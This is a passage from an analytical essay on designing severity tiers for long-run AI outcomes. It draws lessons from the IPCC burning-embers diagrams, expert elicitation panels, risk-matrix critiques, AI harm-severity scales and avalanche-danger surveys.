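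| Global aggregate impacts | 1.3 (1.0–1.5), medium confidence | 2.0 (1.5–2.5), medium confidence | 2.7–3.7 (2.5–4.5), medium confidence |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.9 (0.7–1.0), high confidence | 2.0 (1.5–2.5), medium confidence | No estimate (2.5–4.0), low confidence |

Experts can usually be more confident in a wider range. For global aggregate impacts, they had medium confidence that the change to very high risk lies between 2.5 and 4.5 °C, but only low confidence that it lies between 2.7 and 3.7 °C. For extreme weather, they put the upper end of the change to high risk at 1.5 °C with high confidence, and would have put it at 1.3 °C if medium confidence had been enough. A range is therefore hard to interpret without its confidence level, since a narrow one may reflect either good evidence or experts' willingness to accept lower confidence.

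The format also lets experts decline to give a best estimate. The panel on large-scale singular events gave none for the change to very high risk, and the published table lists it as "not determined". The panel on global aggregate impacts gave only a range. The drawing software required a single number, so the chapter team entered the midpoint, 3.2 °C, which the panel had not chosen.

Blurred boundaries are less useful as triggers. An official who must act when a risk becomes high still has to pick a temperature within the range, and two officials may pick differently. This matters less for long-run AI outcomes, because hardly anyone would use such a grade to set off an alarm on a particular day.

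### Why there is no overall score

*Burning Embers*, a history of the diagram by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, including several IPCC authors, describes how the 2001 writing team concluded that no single measure could capture all the risks that mattered to governments. Early drafts had only three categories, and the team then added extreme events and the distribution of impacts. The team had warned that worldwide totals "treat gains for some as cancelling out losses for others", so a longer growing season in a rich country could hide a famine in a poor one unless distribution had its own column.

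*Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the IPCC* points out that in 2001 the IPCC didn't assess whether any one reason for concern was more important than another. In 2007 the IPCC listed seven criteria for choosing what to worry about, but applied only six. It left out the importance of the system at risk because it thought policymakers should judge that.

An overall score would hide the differences between the risks in the table above. At 2 °C, the risk to unique and threatened systems is already very high, and the risk from extreme weather is about halfway from high to very high. The risk from the uneven distribution of impacts is high, and the other two risks are about halfway between moderate and high. If the IPCC used the highest level as the overall grade, as INES does, the grade would reach very high at about 1.5 °C because of the risk to coral reefs and similar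 systems. It would be the same at 2 °C as at 4 °C, although the other four risks get much worse in between.

Keeping the columns separate still requires value judgements, since each column already contains several kinds of harm. The panel on global aggregate impacts had to weigh economic losses against lost species, and the panel on singular events had to weigh ice sheets against the Amazon rainforest. The columns also overlap. Coral reefs count as unique systems, and their loss also counts as a large-scale singular event because the whole ecosystem could disappear worldwide. The overlap matters little while the columns stay separate, but anyone who averaged them would count the reefs twice.

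Politicians also tend to want a single number, and they found one on the diagram's vertical axis, which shows temperature. The IPCC has never explicitly prescribed a limit of 1.5 or 2 °C, but *Threshold, budget and deadline* argues that the embers diagram helped to establish the idea that there is a threshold. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management* similarly credits it with informing both targets. A limit of 2 °C is a judgement about all five columns at once. The IPCC's authors avoided making that judgement, and governments made it in public negotiations, which seems a reasonable division of labour. The common axis made the judgement much easier because the risks in every column are plotted against the same temperature. Long-run AI outcomes have no agreed counterpart to temperature, so separate columns for them would be harder to compare.

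### How the panels chose the temperatures

For the Sixth Assessment (2021–2023), each reason for concern had its own panel, mostly of IPCC authors. The panels ranged from five listed participants for extreme weather to ten for unique systems. They used a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements when the evidence doesn't settle a question. It combined two established methods, Delphi and Sheffield. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously and revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. In the Sheffield method, they answer privately and then discuss the results until they agree.

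1. **Briefing.** The facilitators gave the experts definitions of the levels and criteria, along with tables of published findings converted to a common temperature scale. Each panel agreed on which risks its column covered. All of them assumed little or no adaptation beyond today's.
2. **First round.** Each expert worked alone and gave three temperatures for each boundary: the lowest plausible value, the highest, and a best estimate that the true value was equally likely to lie above or below. That made nine temperatures, each with a confidence level and, if possible, reasons and references.
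3. **Feedback.** The facilitators compiled the answers, removed the names and sent them back, so that experts could reconsider before they met.
4. **Second round.** The panel met online and its members explained their reasons, no longer anonymously. Each tried to take the view of a "rational impartial observer" of the whole group's knowledge, and they settled on one set of values.
5. **Review.** Chapter authors who hadn't taken part reviewed the results, and left every value as it was.

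The two rounds took about four to six weeks. In some panels, experts used the first round to assess only the risks they knew best, such as those to ice sheets or forests. The group then combined these assessments into a single column during the discussion, so experts did the most difficult weighing in the least anonymous step.

Private answers make it harder for one confident person to dominate, but a panel that has to agree may still drift towards its most persuasive members. An earlier IPCC report on land (2019) allows a partial check, because its eight experts gave two rounds of private answers before they met. For the stability of food supplies, Zommers and colleagues show that the spread of answers narrowed between rounds for the boundaries of moderate and very high risk but hardly changed for high risk. The narrowing could mean that the experts learned from each other's evidence, or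 just that some felt uncomfortable being outliers. Their written explanations are the best way to tell, which is a good reason to publish them.

Zommers and colleagues also recommended that the facilitator be neither a chapter author nor a participant, but at least two of the Sixth Assessment's three facilitators were chapter authors, and the IPCC lists one of them on three of the panels, once as the lead. A designer who wants a scale to survive hostile scrutiny should keep these roles separate, although the overlap doesn't show that the values are biased.

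### Large-scale singular events since 2001

No column has changed more than the one for large-scale singular events. Zommers and colleagues report that its boundary between moderate and high risk fell from about 5.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures in 2001 to below 2 °C in 2018.

| Report | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|
| Third Assessment, 2001 | About 5.5 °C | No such level |
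| Fifth Assessment, 2014 | 1.6–3.6 °C | Not assessed |
| Special report on 1.5 °C, 2018 | Below 2 °C, with the upper end at 2.5 °C | Above 5 °C |
| Sixth Assessment, 2022 | 1.5–2.5 °C, best estimate 2.0 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C |

Much of the fall came from research on ice sheets. By 2014 scientists had evidence that the ice sheets lost a lot of ice during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. By 2018 observations suggested that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet might be in the early stages of an unstable retreat that would continue without further warming.

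The 2022 panel was more cautious about that instability, saying the retreat might also be a direct response to warming and stop if the warming stopped, or be a temporary effect of natural changes in ocean currents. But the panel cited measurements showing that Greenland lost ice more than seven times as fast in 2010–2016 as in 1992–1999, and Antarctica four times as fast. It also considered the drying of the Amazon, where the risk of forest turning into savannah becomes high at around 2 °C of warming.

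The choice of time horizon may affect where the boundary falls as much as the new evidence does. The 2022 panel judged ice sheets mainly by how much sea-level rise they would cause over 2,000 years, which is 2.3 to 3.1 metres for a peak warming of 1.5 °C and 2 to 6 metres for 2 °C. The Fifth Assessment judged that people could adapt to the loss of an ice sheet if it took a millennium or so. Projected sea-level rise by 2100 ranges from about 0.6 metres in the lowest emissions scenario to 1.35 metres in the highest, so a panel that looked no further than 2100 might have placed the boundary at a higher temperature using the same science. Grades of long-run outcomes are comparable only if they use the same time horizon, so the horizon has to be fixed before grading begins.

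The boundary of very high risk is less certain. It fell from above 5 °C to between 2.5 and 4 °C in four years. The panel had low confidence in the new range because projections of sea-level rise are very uncertain at high temperatures and because different systems reach very high risk at different levels of warming.

### New evidence or new judges

A boundary may move because the world is more dangerous than scientists thought, or because the panel, the definitions or the measurements changed, as all three did between 2001 and 2022.

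Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant 2007 chapter had worked on its 2001 predecessor. The 2001 chapter used broad bands of temperature, so small differences between it and later reports may mean nothing. The meaning of the color white also changed, from virtually no impact in 2001 to no impacts that scientists could attribute to climate change in 2014. The risk from extreme weather seemed to fall slightly between 2007 and 2014, which is hard to explain by the weather itself. Zommers and colleagues think the stricter test for white may partly explain it.

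Changes in the temperature record had a small effect on the risk boundaries. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, calculate that better data on past warming would move the Fifth Assessment's boundaries up by 0.08 °C, while several boundaries moved by about 1 °C between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. The revised record still matters for small shifts. The boundary of moderate risk for the distribution of impacts rose by 0.2 °C in the Sixth Assessment, partly because scientists had revised their estimate of how warm the world already was.

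Zommers and colleagues conclude that advances in science explain most of the changes, although they say a full analysis would need a separate study. Their conclusion is plausible for singular events, where the research on ice is easy to identify. But many of them helped make these assessments, and nobody seems to have directly tested the effect of changing the panel.

A simple test would be to ask each new panel to grade the old evidence before it sees the new. Suppose the old panel put a boundary at 3.0 °C, and the new panel puts it at 2.6 °C using the old evidence and at 2.0 °C after reading the recent studies. The change of judges or definitions then accounts for 0.4 °C of the fall, and the new evidence for 0.6 °C. The test would probably overstate the effect of the new panel, because experts can't really forget what they have read since the last assessment. Keeping a few members from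 one panel to the next would provide another check. Either check would cost little compared with an assessment, and would be even more useful for AI outcomes, where opinions change quickly and there is little physical evidence.

### The missing diagram of 2007

The Fourth Assessment (2007) included the reasons for concern in its text but not an updated diagram, although early drafts had a placeholder for one. Zommers and colleagues report that some of those involved thought the choice of categories and the placing of the boundaries both relied too much on expert judgement.

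Governments also objected. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* quotes a New York Times blog post by the journalist Andrew Revkin, which attributed the main opposition to officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Grist took this as obstruction by countries that wanted to do nothing about climate change, which may be right. But the objection about expert judgement was fair at the time, whatever the motives behind it, because the 2001 authors had reached their boundaries by discussion at their meetings and hadn't documented how.

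Government representatives help to approve the IPCC's main summaries, and nearly 450 people attended the meeting in Valencia that finalised the Fourth Assessment, according to IISD's *27th Session of the IPCC* (2007). Government involvement gives the summaries unusual authority, but it also makes the clearest picture the easiest one to block. The updated diagram, which governments didn't get, appeared in an academic journal in 2009. It was considerably more alarming than the 2001 version they had, because the boundary between moderate and high risk had fallen by an average of 1.35 °C across the columns.

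Academic critics continued to complain that the method was opaque and varied between reports. One group called the IPCC's use of expert judgement "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". Others wanted the IPCC to publish the full range of its experts' views, including their disagreements.

The IPCC's authors answered these criticisms gradually:

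- In 2014 they defined the levels more precisely, added the very high level, and identified 102 key risks to support their judgements. Confidence levels for the boundaries came in at about the same time.
- In the 2019 report on land, they used a formal elicitation for the first time, with a shared database of more than 300 articles. They also agreed on numerical cutoffs. A risk was moderate, for instance, if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people.
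- In a 2019 report on the oceans, they scored the risks from sea-level rise on nine measures, such as coastal flooding and the density of buildings, and subtracted points for protective measures.

The procedure for the Sixth Assessment built on the land report. It addresses the complaint about opacity better than the complaint about disagreement, because the published tables give each panel's agreed values but not the spread of first-round answers. A formal procedure can also be too demanding. A draft of the chapter on Central and South America included an embers diagram, but it was removed because the elicitation was difficult to carry out.

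A grading procedure cannot remove value judgements, such as how many deaths make an impact severe, but it can show where experts made them, so that readers who disagree can work out what would change.

### Adding up the embers

IPCC authors have gone well beyond the original five columns and now draw embers for particular risks, such as heat deaths in Europe or crop failures in Africa. Almost 90 per cent of all embers date from the Sixth Assessment cycle. Marbaix and colleagues collected every ember since 2001 in a public database. To get an overall picture, they converted the risk levels into numbers, from 0 for undetectable to 3 for very high, which the IPCC had avoided doing.

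There were 121 embers, not counting the five reasons for concern and cases that assume high adaptation. The median risk rises from moderate to high between 1.5 °C and about 2 °C in the regional embers, and between 1.5 °C and 2.3 °C in the global ones. These ranges are close to those in the separate columns for distribution and global aggregate impacts. This gives some reassurance that the panels' broad judgements matched the detailed ones, although both relied on many of the same authors and studies.

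Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge that any such index is partly arbitrary. Its mean has the same problem as an average of Mercalli levels, though the median partly avoids it.

The index also has a maximum. The worst tenth of the risks reach very high by 2 to 2.5 °C, and further warming can't move them any higher on the scale. Marbaix and colleagues point out that this partly reflects a real limit, because some losses, such as the extinction of a species, can't get worse. But a risk can also keep growing within a level, and the colours don't show that growth.

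The individual embers are often more informative than the summary. At 2 °C, the risks to ocean ecosystems range from undetectable for life on the deep seabed to very high for warm-water corals, and an average would describe neither. The ratings also depend on how much adaptation is assumed. For people and the services they get from nature, strong adaptation lowers the median risk at 2 °C from high to moderate. The five reasons for concern assume little or no extra adaptation, so they show what may happen if people adapt little, which isn't necessarily the most likely future.

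Gaps in the database could also mislead readers. Only about half of the world's regions have their own embers, and Asia and South America have none. A missing ember may mean the evidence was too thin or the authors ran out of time, but it doesn't mean the risk is low. Any multi-column scale would benefit from a separate mark for "not assessed", so that readers don't confuse a gap with the lowest level.

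For the Seventh Assessment, Marbaix and colleagues recommend covering every region, grading each risk under several levels of adaptation, and recording the experts' reasons for each boundary as they choose it. They would also like assessment authors to regrade the same risks using the same definitions, and to change the method only where necessary. So far, only the five original columns can be compared across assessments. These are researchers' proposals rather than IPCC decisions, but the IPCC could adopt some of them in its planned update of the technical guidelines on impacts and adaptation.

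## Setting the number, width and top of the tiers

The designer of a scale for long-run outcomes has to decide how many tiers to use, where each one ends and whether the highest has a limit. These choices determine how much readers can work out from the tiers. One way to compare designs is by how much they let readers work out about the expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Tiers can only narrow that average to a range.

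### What five tiers reveal about the expected loss

Suppose a forecaster sorts possible futures into five tiers by the fraction of value lost and gives each tier a probability. The figures in this example are invented.

| Tier | Value lost | Probability | Least it can add to the expected loss | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.1% | 50% | 0 | 0.05 points |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 25% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
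| 3 | 1–10% | 15% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10–90% | 8% | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 90–100% | 2% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 2.775 | 11.0 |

The expected loss is between about 2.8 per cent, the total if every outcome lies at the bottom of its tier, and about 11 per cent, the total if every outcome lies at the top.

If the forecaster had used a single cutoff at 90 per cent, readers would know only that the chance of a loss above it is 2 per cent. The expected loss could be anywhere from 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 per cent to 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 90, which is about 90 per cent.

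This comparison is a little unfair to the binary concept, because 90 per cent is a poor cutoff for this purpose. With a single cutoff at 10 per cent, the range would run from 0.1 × 10 = 1 per cent to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 per cent, so one well-placed cutoff provides most of the precision of the four. But it would put extinction in the same class as the loss of an eighth of the future's value.

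Each tier widens the range of the expected loss by its probability times its width. Tier 4 adds 0.08 × 80 = 6.4 of the total 8.2 percentage points. Splitting it at 50 per cent would roughly halve its contribution, however the 8 per cent divides. If 5 per cent goes to the lower part and 3 per cent to the upper, the expected loss is between 4.0 and 9.0 per cent. Splitting tier 1 would narrow the range by less than 0.05 points, although that tier holds half of the probability.

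The calculation treats the probabilities as exact. If the forecaster moved one percentage point from tier 1 to tier 5, both ends of the range would rise by about a point.

### Equal, logarithmic and faster spacing

The simplest rule is to make all the tiers equally wide. Five equal tiers of 20 points each would leave a 20-point range for the expected loss, whatever the probabilities. The designer would need 13 equal tiers to get a narrower range than the five unequal ones give. At least 90 per cent of the probability in the example would also fall in the lowest equal tier, so the scale would not distinguish between most futures.

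Logarithmic spacing makes each cutoff a fixed multiple of the previous one, such as 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. This limits the relative error, rather than the absolute error, in estimating a loss from its tier. If an outcome is in tier 3, between 1 and 10 per cent, a guess of 3.2 per cent (the square root of 1 × 10) is wrong by a factor of at most 3.2.

The five tiers depart from logarithmic spacing above a loss of 10 per cent, because that spacing would put all losses from 10 to 100 per cent in a single tier. A designer who cares about near-total losses could instead apply logarithmic spacing to the value that remains, with cutoffs at losses of 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent. The extra tiers would hardly affect the expected loss, but they would separate futures whose remaining value differs tenfold.

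Some scales widen even faster. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They grade possible harms from an AI system on six Harm Severity Levels:

| Level | Deaths, from | Multiple of the previous cutoff | Damage, from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | – | $10 million | Bad multi-car crash |
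| 2, tragic | 20 | 20 | $200 million | Plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | 35 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | 57 | $40 billion | Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | 88 | $35 trillion | Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | 143 | $400 trillion | Third World War |

The cutoffs for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) and rounding the results. The first cutoff is 21, the next is 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on up to about 503 million. The next product would be 117 billion, roughly fourteen times the number of people alive, so level 6 has no upper cutoff.

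Wisakanto and colleagues justify the accelerating steps by saying that harm from AI can cascade through society, from local incidents to threats to civilisation. They also say they chose the starting point to give practical cutoffs. The practical argument seems stronger, because six levels cover a range that would need nine levels with tenfold steps, and raters are likely to be less sure of the size of a vast disaster than of a small one.

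The disadvantage is that the scale is least precise where most of the harm may be. A 1 per cent chance of a level 2 event means between 0.2 and 7 expected deaths, while a 1 per cent chance of a level 5 event means between 35,000 and 5 million.

A scale with several measures of harm also needs a check that they agree. Most of the damage cutoffs correspond to $10 million per death. At that rate the level 4 cutoff would be $400 billion, but the published figure is $40 billion. The published cutoff for jobs falls from 12 million people out of work at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5. Both look like mistakes, but anyone who applied the jobs cutoff literally would give the closure of a large factory complex the same level as the Second World War.

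JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, notes that there is no scientific method for setting the cutoffs between tiers and that many practitioners just use the ones in their company's documents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, used a single severity scale for 24 kinds of risk. The researchers asked six experts to think aloud while using a draft, and adjusted the cutoffs in response. They still considered some imprecision unavoidable when one scale has to cover so much.

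The number of tiers also affects how people use them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that a scale with few levels is easier to apply and that an odd number gives raters a neutral middle. People also tend to avoid the extremes, so he suggests sometimes adding a level beyond the worst one that raters are meant to use. This would work less well on a scale that ends in extinction, which leaves little room for a worse level.

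### Cases on either side of a cutoff

Every cutoff separates some cases that are nearly identical. On the invented scale, losses of 9.9 and 10.1 per cent belong to different tiers, while losses of 10.1 and 89.9 per cent belong to the same one. Suppose a single future accounts for 5 percentage points of the 15 per cent probability in tier 3, and the forecaster raises its estimated loss from 9.9 to 10.1 per cent. The expected loss rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but the future moves to tier 4, so the upper end of the range rises from 11 to 15 per cent.

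Such edge effects give people a reason to argue about borderline cases. Krisper describes a method for rating hazards in cars, in which a small change to one rating can lower the required safety level from D to C and halve the cost of development. Engineers may rate exposure to a hazard by how often it occurs or by how long it lasts, and switching between the two can change the result. It's also unclear where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs, because one level covers "a few times a year" and the next covers "once a month or more often".

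Numerical cutoffs can leave gaps too. Wisakanto and colleagues use tenfold steps for probability down to 1 in 100 million, but their lowest level begins at 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no level.

Narrower tiers make each jump smaller but put more cases near an edge. Suppose losses are spread evenly, and raters' estimates are wrong by up to 5 points in either direction, with every error equally likely. If tiers are 20 points wide, about one rating in eight will be in the wrong tier. This rises to one in four with 10-point tiers and one in two with 5-point tiers. A designer who knows roughly how large raters' errors are can use this to decide when to stop adding tiers. Raters can also divide a borderline outcome's probability between two tiers, which avoids the jump without changing the scale.

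### A top tier without a limit

Tier 5 adds little uncertainty in the example because losses cannot exceed 100 per cent. If some futures are worse than painless extinction, losses can exceed 100 per cent, and the expected loss is at least 2.8 per cent with no upper limit.

The other four tiers together add at most 9 points. Tier 5, with a probability of 2 per cent, would add more than that if its average loss exceeded 450 per cent. If its average loss were 10,000 per cent, it would add 200 points, and the other tiers would hardly affect the total.

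The average loss in an open tier can depend on how quickly larger losses become rarer, which nobody can measure. Suppose the chance that a loss in the top tier exceeds x is (c/x)^a, where c is the cutoff and a higher a means that larger losses become rarer more quickly. For a above 1, the average loss is c × a/(a − 1), which is twice the cutoff if a is 2 and eleven times the cutoff if a is 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. A handful of past disasters would be too few to distinguish reliably between these values of a, and there are no past cases of permanent, worldwide dystopia.

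It seems better to leave the top tier out of the total than to add another tier for outcomes worse than extinction, because the new tier would have the same problem. The forecaster in the example could report an expected loss of 1 to 9 per cent from tiers 1 to 4 and, separately, a 2 per cent chance of tier 5. Readers could then decide how much weight to give the worst cases and see how much their conclusions depended on that weight.

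### Tiers for probability as well as severity

The five-tier example keeps probability as a number. Many organisations put probability into tiers too, then look up a rating on a risk matrix, a grid with rows for probability and columns for severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox compared these ratings with a simple measure of risk, probability multiplied by severity, and found that they often disagreed.

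Wisakanto and colleagues use a grid with nine levels of probability and six of severity, and each combination has a risk level from 0 to 9. The four invented events below show both main problems.

| Event | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50 million | 600 million | 12 | 6 |
| B | 1 in 125 | 30,000 | 240 | 5 |
| C | 1 in 12,500 | 400 million | 32,000 | 6 |
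| D | 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 7 |

Events A and C share a level although C has more than 2,500 times as many expected deaths. Cox called this range compression. Events A and B show rank reversal, since A gets the higher level despite having a twentieth of B's expected deaths.

Giving extra weight to vast catastrophes could defend ranking A above B, but the grid also ranks D above C, although C would kill far more people and has 160 times the expected deaths. Anyone who multiplies probability by badness and ranks A above B must think 600 million deaths are more than 400,000 times as bad as 30,000. To rank D above C as well, they must think 400 million deaths are less than 2,500 times as bad as 1,000. Both rankings together imply that 600 million deaths are more than 160 times as bad as 400 million, which is hard to believe. The grid has this implication because its cutoff at 500 million deaths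 puts the two in different tiers. Wisakanto and colleagues do tell users to read the levels alongside the full record of scenarios and reasons, which would reveal such cases.

Cox's own example, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both would probably get the highest frequency rating, so the severity of a single leak decides the risk rating, and the leak that loses less fuel per week is rated as the higher risk. This is another effect of an open top tier, here on the frequency axis.

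Better cutoffs can't remove these errors completely. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that lines of equal risk slope downwards across the grid, while cell edges are horizontal and vertical. Some cells must therefore contain points on both sides of a line. The Torino scale uses diagonal boundaries instead.

Cox asked what a grid could still achieve, and set three modest conditions:

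- Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one.
- A small increase in probability and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red.
- Equal risks should have the same colour, as far as possible, at the red and green extremes.

On a three-by-three grid, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. If the bottom row covers probabilities from zero to a third, a 30 per cent chance of the worst possible outcome must be green, because it shares a cell with outcomes that are almost impossible. A grid for grading extinction risk therefore needs a very narrow lowest tier for probability.

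### Worse than random

A matrix can even do worse than a coin toss when severe hazards tend to be improbable and mild ones probable. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example, in which a hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75, both values run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix rates a hazard medium if either value is high, and low if neither is.

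- A hazard with severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. Its risk is 0.14 and its rating is low.
- A hazard with severity 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. Its risk is 0.035 and its rating is medium.

Every hazard rated low on this line has a risk above 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below it. The matrix therefore puts every pair of one low-rated and one medium-rated hazard in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right. When severity and frequency rise together, most hazards lie between the low–low and high–high corners, where the matrix works well.

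Vatanpour and colleagues expect the negative pattern to be common, because people work hardest to prevent the most serious harms. They tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), and infections rated low differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. They found reversals only after adding invented infections that fitted the same pattern.

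They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them. This is only partly reassuring, because the test covered just twelve infections and the "true" risks depended on severity scores that the researchers assigned by judgement, in tenfold steps from 10 to 100,000. Other defenders value matrices mainly for starting a discussion and keeping it on the most serious risks. For that purpose an occasional reversal may not matter much, as long as nobody uses the colours to divide a budget.

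In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology try to repair the method. Their example compares two forecasts under a system that issues warnings for probabilities of at least 10 per cent. The first gives a 9 per cent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather. The second gives an 11 per cent chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. If each tier is assessed separately, only the second forecast triggers a warning, although the first gives a 27 per cent chance of weather that is at least moderate.

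They solve this by defining the tiers as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster gives a probability for each, and the highest resulting warning applies, so an increase in likelihood or severity can never lower the warning. This also makes it easier to add tiers. If the tiers were separate, splitting one would divide its probability and could prevent a warning, but the probability of "this level or worse" stays the same when a tier is split.

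Krisper would rather replace matrices with numerical ranges and simulations. That is good advice for fuel leaks, which people can measure. For long-run AI outcomes, forecasters may disagree about severity by orders of magnitude, and a simulation would need those disputed numbers as inputs. Combining severity tiers with numerical probabilities avoids the worst errors of a matrix without requiring an exact value for every future.

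### Summarising ordered levels without averages

Raters often also do arithmetic with the level numbers, and Stevens's warning about means applies there too. Some hospitals multiply separate ratings for a failure's severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect. A product of 60 could then mean 10 × 2 × 3 or 3 × 4 × 5, and the two failures might call for quite different precautions. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, uses this method but concedes that multiplying ordinal ratings, or averaging them across raters, lacks formal validity.

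Two recent papers treat the severity of AI harms as strictly ordinal. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. It proposes an index called AIH instead of an average severity score. AIH is the area under a line that plots the level, divided by the number of levels, against the cumulative share of cases, so it is higher when more cases are at the upper levels.

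Vei and colleagues applied the index to 816 annotations of AI incidents. They ranked nine groups of victims, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, and used a group's rank as the severity level. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51. The order of the harm categories hardly changed when they swapped up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups. But across all possible rankings of the groups, the score for political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86.

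AIH still effectively averages ranks. With M levels, the area equals (average rank − 0.5)/M. Vei and colleagues acknowledge that AIH is a linear function of an older index based on average ranks. Changing the top label from 9 to 10 has no effect, because the index uses only ranks, but adding a tier can reverse a comparison.

When categories are compared by average rank, which one looks worse can depend on where the designer wanted more detail. Suppose half of all crashes are at level 1 and half at level 3, while all scams are at level 2, so both categories average 2. If the designer splits level 1 and all the minor crashes fall in its lower half, crashes average 2.5 and scams 3. If the designer splits level 3 instead and all the severe crashes fall in its upper half, crashes average 2.5 and scams 2.

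*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies AIH to 1,498 incidents from an MIT tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct harm, AIH is highest for malicious content, at 0.359, and lowest for environmental harm, at 0.250. These values correspond to average ratings of about 1.65 and 1.00.

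Giudici and colleagues combine the three ratings using versions of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. The order of the categories then reverses, with environmental harm first and malicious content last. These indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, and nearly all the environmental ratings are at level 1. On their main index, a category would score 0.46 whether all its incidents were at level 1 or all were at level 5. The index ignores the order of the levels, which is the only information an ordinal scale gives about severity. The researchers warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but they still suggest it could help to identify categories that need attention.

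Other summaries use the order of the tiers without assuming distances between them. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among an AI system's scenarios, much as INES uses the highest of its three ratings. The maximum stays valid under any renumbering that keeps the tiers in order, but it doesn't show whether one scenario or fifty reached that level. They therefore also publish a count of scenarios for each combination of severity and probability.

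A reader can compare two forecasts by the probability of reaching each tier or worse. A policy that lowers this probability at every tier improves the forecast, no matter how much worse each tier is than the one below. Often, though, one forecast is worse at some tiers and better at others, as with the crashes and scams. All the scams and half of the crashes are at level 2 or above, but only crashes reach level 3. To decide which category is worse, someone has to judge how much worse level 3 is than level 2 and state that judgement openly.

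## Checking whether readers understand the tiers

When a scale gives only the order of its levels, readers have to guess how far apart the levels are. Many seem to assume equal steps, even when the danger rises much faster than that. The best evidence comes from avalanche warnings.

### Equal steps on an unequal scale

Forecasters in North America rate avalanche danger for skiers and other backcountry travellers as Low, Moderate, Considerable, High or Extreme. Researchers estimate that the danger increases two- to fourfold with each level, which would make Extreme 16 to 256 times as dangerous as Low.

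*A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) analyses 3,195 responses to a 2019 survey of backcountry travellers in the United States and Canada. One task was to mark the range of severity that each level covers on a line from 0 (no hazard) to 100 (widespread large avalanches that reach the valley floor). Of the 2,684 people who gave usable answers, 65 per cent drew roughly equal steps, 28 per cent drew steps that shrink towards the top, and only 7 per cent drew steps that grow, the pattern closest to the scientific view.

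If Extreme is 100 and the danger doubles with each level, Considerable should be at 25. Someone who assumes equal steps would put it near 50 and think Extreme is only twice as dangerous as Considerable, instead of four times.

The survey may overstate this error because it didn't define a unit of severity. Some people may have used the line as seismologists use magnitude, with each equal step multiplying severity by the same factor. But when people chose between slopes in separate experiments, their preferences also changed by about the same amount with each level.

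People with professional-level avalanche training were no more likely than others to correctly draw each step up the scale as larger than the last. This may be because even experienced skiers rarely see an avalanche and so get little feedback. Readers of a scale for long-run outcomes would get no feedback at all.

The error also seemed to have little effect on what people planned to do. About 91 per cent said they would stay out of the backcountry at Extreme, and 62 per cent said they would stay out at both High and Extreme, with no obvious difference based on the steps they had drawn. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people respond more to the advice printed with each level than to the spacing between levels. That is reassuring for a scale that comes with advice, but less so for a scale of long-run outcomes, because people would need the distances between levels to weigh one outcome against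 another.

Readers also had trouble with the names of the levels. When survey respondents who don't normally read the bulletins were asked to put the five names in order, 26 of 35 succeeded. Seven of the nine who failed had misplaced Considerable. Among people who use the ratings, just over two thirds could recall all five levels in order. The share was 93 per cent for most of those with professional-level training and more than 20 days a season in the backcountry, but 32 per cent for people with no training and ten days or fewer. Less experienced people also tend to rely on the rating the most.

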